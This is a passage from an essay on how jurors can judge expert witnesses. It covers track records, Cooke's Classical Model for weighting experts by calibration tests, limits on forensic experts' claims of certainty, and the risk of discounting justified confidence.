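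Levy worries that scientists depend on one another all the time, and that only people in the field can tell when they do so too much. This is a serious problem for a member of the public trying to assess a whole science, but less so in a trial with two or three witnesses, because a lawyer can ask each of them what they knew about the others' conclusions before reaching their own. The FBI's examiners in the Mayfield case could easily have answered that question.

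Anyone who relies on other experts' appraisals has to decide which appraisers to trust. Goldman treats a degree or professional certificate as a form of agreement, since the people who award it are satisfied that the candidate has mastered what they regard as the basics. A certificate therefore can't reveal a mistake that the whole profession shares. Levy adds that long-running disputes usually have well-credentialed people on both sides. For example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences helped people spread doubt about established science.

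Evidence of bias is often easier for a juror to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies could have chosen to fund studies of more promising drugs. But if a funder's studies are favourable 95 per cent of the time, one more favourable result is not very informative, while an unfavourable one deserves attention. In a trial, clients usually pay both experts, so the fees give little reason to prefer either. An expert who concedes a point that hurts the client is more believable on that point.

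Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. People today can't check whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't, and a novice can see this without understanding how the expert does it. Goldman concedes that jurors can't leave the courtroom to collect track records.

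Levy replies that the available records often concern the wrong thing. If a car stops properly after a mechanic replaces its brake pads, the owner knows that the mechanic can fit pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. A fire investigator's list of convictions has the same weakness, because it shows that juries believed him but not whether he was right about the fires.

Levy draws many of his examples from public controversies such as climate change, where people with money and skill can cast doubt on the records. He concludes that the five sources only help people extend the trust they already have. A juror must also trust somebody to say that a test was fair and resembled the case. But comparing an expert's answers with an answer key takes much less expertise than deciding how a fire began.

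### Weighting experts by their test scores

If no track record exists, a court or an agency can create one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way of doing this in the 1980s called the Classical Model. Governments and researchers have since used it on questions such as nuclear safety and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It works like this:

1. Each expert answers some questions from the field whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn, along with the questions they actually need answered.
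2. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time.
3. The organisers score the expert's statistical accuracy, by working out how likely a well-calibrated person would be to do this badly through luck.
4. They also score informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrow.
5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and then take a weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

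Suppose the truth falls outside 4 of an expert's 10 ranges. A well-calibrated expert would expect 1 such miss and would have 4 or more by chance only about 1.3 per cent of the time, so the first expert would get a very low weight or none.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. The organisers had admitted the experts to the panels only after checking their credentials. Even so, about three-quarters of the experts failed the statistical accuracy test at the usual 5 per cent level.

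The differences between the experts reflected skill as well as luck. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned each panel's answers to imaginary experts a thousand times. If skill made no difference, the real experts' average accuracy should have beaten 95 per cent of the shuffled panels in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate, however, that in perhaps a fifth of the panels the experts may have been equally good or equally bad.

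Researchers tested whether the weights help by calculating them from about 80 per cent of the questions in each study and scoring the result on the rest. The weighted average beat a simple average of the same experts in 42 of the 49 studies. It did better because it was more precise, although its statistical accuracy was slightly lower. Cooke invented the method, and these comparisons use its own scoring rule, which may favour it.

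Errors in the middle estimates are a more neutral measure. The usual approach of averaging everybody's best guess produced errors 1.65 times as large as the test-based weights did. The test-based weights therefore reduced errors by about 39 per cent, not the 65 per cent that Cooke and colleagues report. Most of the improvement came from averaging the experts' full probabilities instead of their best guesses, which reduced errors by about 32 per cent even with every expert weighted equally. Weighting by test scores then reduced the remaining error by roughly another 12 per cent.

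Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. Their median estimates averaged 533, but the median of their combined probability distribution was close to 200, with or without weights based on test performance.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can also create false precision. Suppose one expert's 90 per cent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. The average is 5 to 6, a range that is just as narrow and that both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging their probabilities instead gives weight to both original ranges. Jurors may make the same mistake when they split the difference between an accountant who estimates a loss of 1 million and one who estimates 10 million. If the accountants disagree about whether a contract would have been renewed, for example, the true loss could be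 near either figure and is unlikely to be 5.5 million.

Relying only on the best scorer would also be a mistake. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the researchers recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the share ranged from none to all of it, depending on which questions were used. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports a computer simulation with eight experts and 20 test questions. Plain test-based weights reduced error on new questions by 13 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights. A version that tuned the weights to get the best test score gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts and gained little or nothing.

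A court could use the same idea on a small scale. Suppose the professor puts the probability of arson at 99 per cent and his rival puts it at 30. A simple average is about 65 per cent. If both had judged a set of test fires, and she had scored well enough to get four times his weight, the average would be 0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 30, or about 44 per cent. Neither figure comes near proof beyond reasonable doubt. The test fires would cost money, and the result would be much less dependable than one from Cooke's studies, because two experts make a very small panel and each side has picked its own.

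### What the law lets experts claim

Judges and government departments have tried to get experts to overstate less. The committee that amended Rule 702 in 2023 partly wanted to restrain experts who use a sound method but claim too much for it. The committee explained in its note that an opinion must stay within what the expert's basis and method can support. It called this "especially pertinent" to forensic experts, whom it had warned against claiming absolute certainty.

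The National Academies illustrate the problem with *United States v. Machado-Erazo* (2018). An expert told the jury precisely where the defendant's phone had been, although the technology could place it only within a general area. The appeal court held that the trial judge should not have allowed this. In the case about the kidnapper's car, *United States v. Protho* (2022), a fibre analyst was more careful, saying that her comparison could never link a fibre to one source and exclude all others. The appeal court upheld the decision to let her testify. But careful wording doesn't make a poor method better, and one of the judges thought her evidence should have been excluded because the government had not shown that fibre comparison was reliable.

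Lawyers also like experts to say that they hold an opinion "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". The National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body, objected that the phrase has no scientific meaning. The sciences have no agreed threshold for it, so one witness might use it when 60 per cent sure and another only when 99 per cent sure. In the Department of Justice's *Recommendations of the National Commission on Forensic Science* (2016), the Attorney General told the department's laboratories to make sure their examiners did not use it, and told prosecutors to avoid it unless a judge or the law required it.

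The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports* is a set of documents that tell its examiners what they may say in each discipline. The current firearms document took effect in August 2023. Under its terms, as published by the Department of Justice, an examiner must not:

- claim with "absolute or 100% certainty" that two marks came from the same source;
- claim that they came from one source to the exclusion of all others;
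- call the method infallible or say that it has a zero error rate;
- give a numerical probability without relevant data to support it;
- present a career total of examinations as direct proof that a conclusion is accurate.

The Department of Justice has a similar rule about career totals for fingerprint examiners. In both disciplines, examiners may still mention the total when describing their qualifications or experience. This distinction is right, since 20,000 comparisons show that someone has practised, but not how many they got right. Jurors may not notice it, though, because an examiner who gives the number as a qualification and then declares a match has told them the same things they would have heard without the rule.

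The firearms document also allows examiners to claim near-certainty, since it defines an identification as the opinion that the probability of different sources is "so small that it is negligible". But suppose the odds that a bullet came from a particular gun were 1 to 20 before the examination. At the error rates in the FBI Laboratory's study, a declared match would still leave about a 15 per cent chance that it came from another gun, which most people would not call negligible.

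These documents apply only to the department's own examiners and give defendants no enforceable rights. The department reviewed them against the 2023 amendment and decided they needed no changes. Judges can find the wider law in *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition*, by Gostin, Cabrera and colleagues (31 December 2025). Schachtman Law's *The Reference Manual's Chapter on Expert Witness Testimony Admissibility* (2026) notes that the Federal Judicial Center, one of the manual's two publishers, has since removed a chapter on climate science from its version. The chapter on expert testimony is still there.

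### Does discounting punish experts who are right to be sure?

Some experts are certain because the evidence is overwhelming and they have learned to recognise it. A juror who discounts their confidence as much as everyone else's wastes good evidence. Kahneman thinks many professionals work in regular conditions with good feedback, and that even their quick judgements deserve to be taken seriously.

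A juror who can't tell which experts' confidence is justified will trust those experts too little if she discounts everyone's. Suppose that 100 experts each say they are 95 per cent sure. Forty of them are right 95 per cent of the time when they say this, and the other sixty are right 65 per cent of the time. A juror who knows only this should give each opinion a probability of 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 65, or 77 per cent. That is 18 points too low for the forty better experts and 12 points too high for the others. Accepting every expert's "95 per cent" would be right for the forty but 30 points too high for the rest.

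Test results would remove most of this unfairness, because an expert with a good record could show it and have the 95 per cent accepted. This would also give experts a reason to take tests. If courts reward certainty itself, every expert, including the sixty, has a reason to sound certain, and jurors soon can't learn anything from an expert's tone.

DNA evidence shows how testing can justify belief in a very strong claim. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), prosecutors relied on a program called STRmix, which calculates how strongly a mixture of DNA points to a particular person. Its likelihood ratio for the defendant's DNA on a gun was 49 million. The National Academies describe tests on laboratory-made mixtures in which the program excluded 99.1 per cent of people whose DNA was not in the mixture. It gave extremely low ratios to the roughly 1 per cent it failed to exclude.

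It would therefore be wrong to treat the 49 million as a bare "match" with a 1 per cent error rate. The program's mistakes came with small numbers, not large ones, so a larger number was stronger evidence. The appeal court held that the trial judge should have admitted the evidence. Even so, those tests can't detect sample mix-ups. If mix-ups produced a false match once in 10,000 cases, the true likelihood ratio of a reported match could not be above 10,000, whatever figure the program printed.

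Discounting every expert's confidence by the same amount would hurt the side with the burden of proof, because that side needs its expert's opinion more. A patient who sues a surgeon, for example, may be able to prove negligence only through an expert. Warnings have sometimes made mock jurors doubt strong evidence as much as weak evidence. Jurors should therefore base the discount on something they know about the expert, such as a missing test result or an opinion formed after reading a colleague's report.

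Some honest experts will still get less weight than they deserve. A pathologist who sees a very rare injury can't produce a score from a hundred similar cases, but may be right to be certain. If the pathologist can point to physical findings that other doctors can examine, and explain why the obvious alternatives don't fit, a juror can still give the opinion a great deal of weight, because it no longer depends on how sure the pathologist feels.
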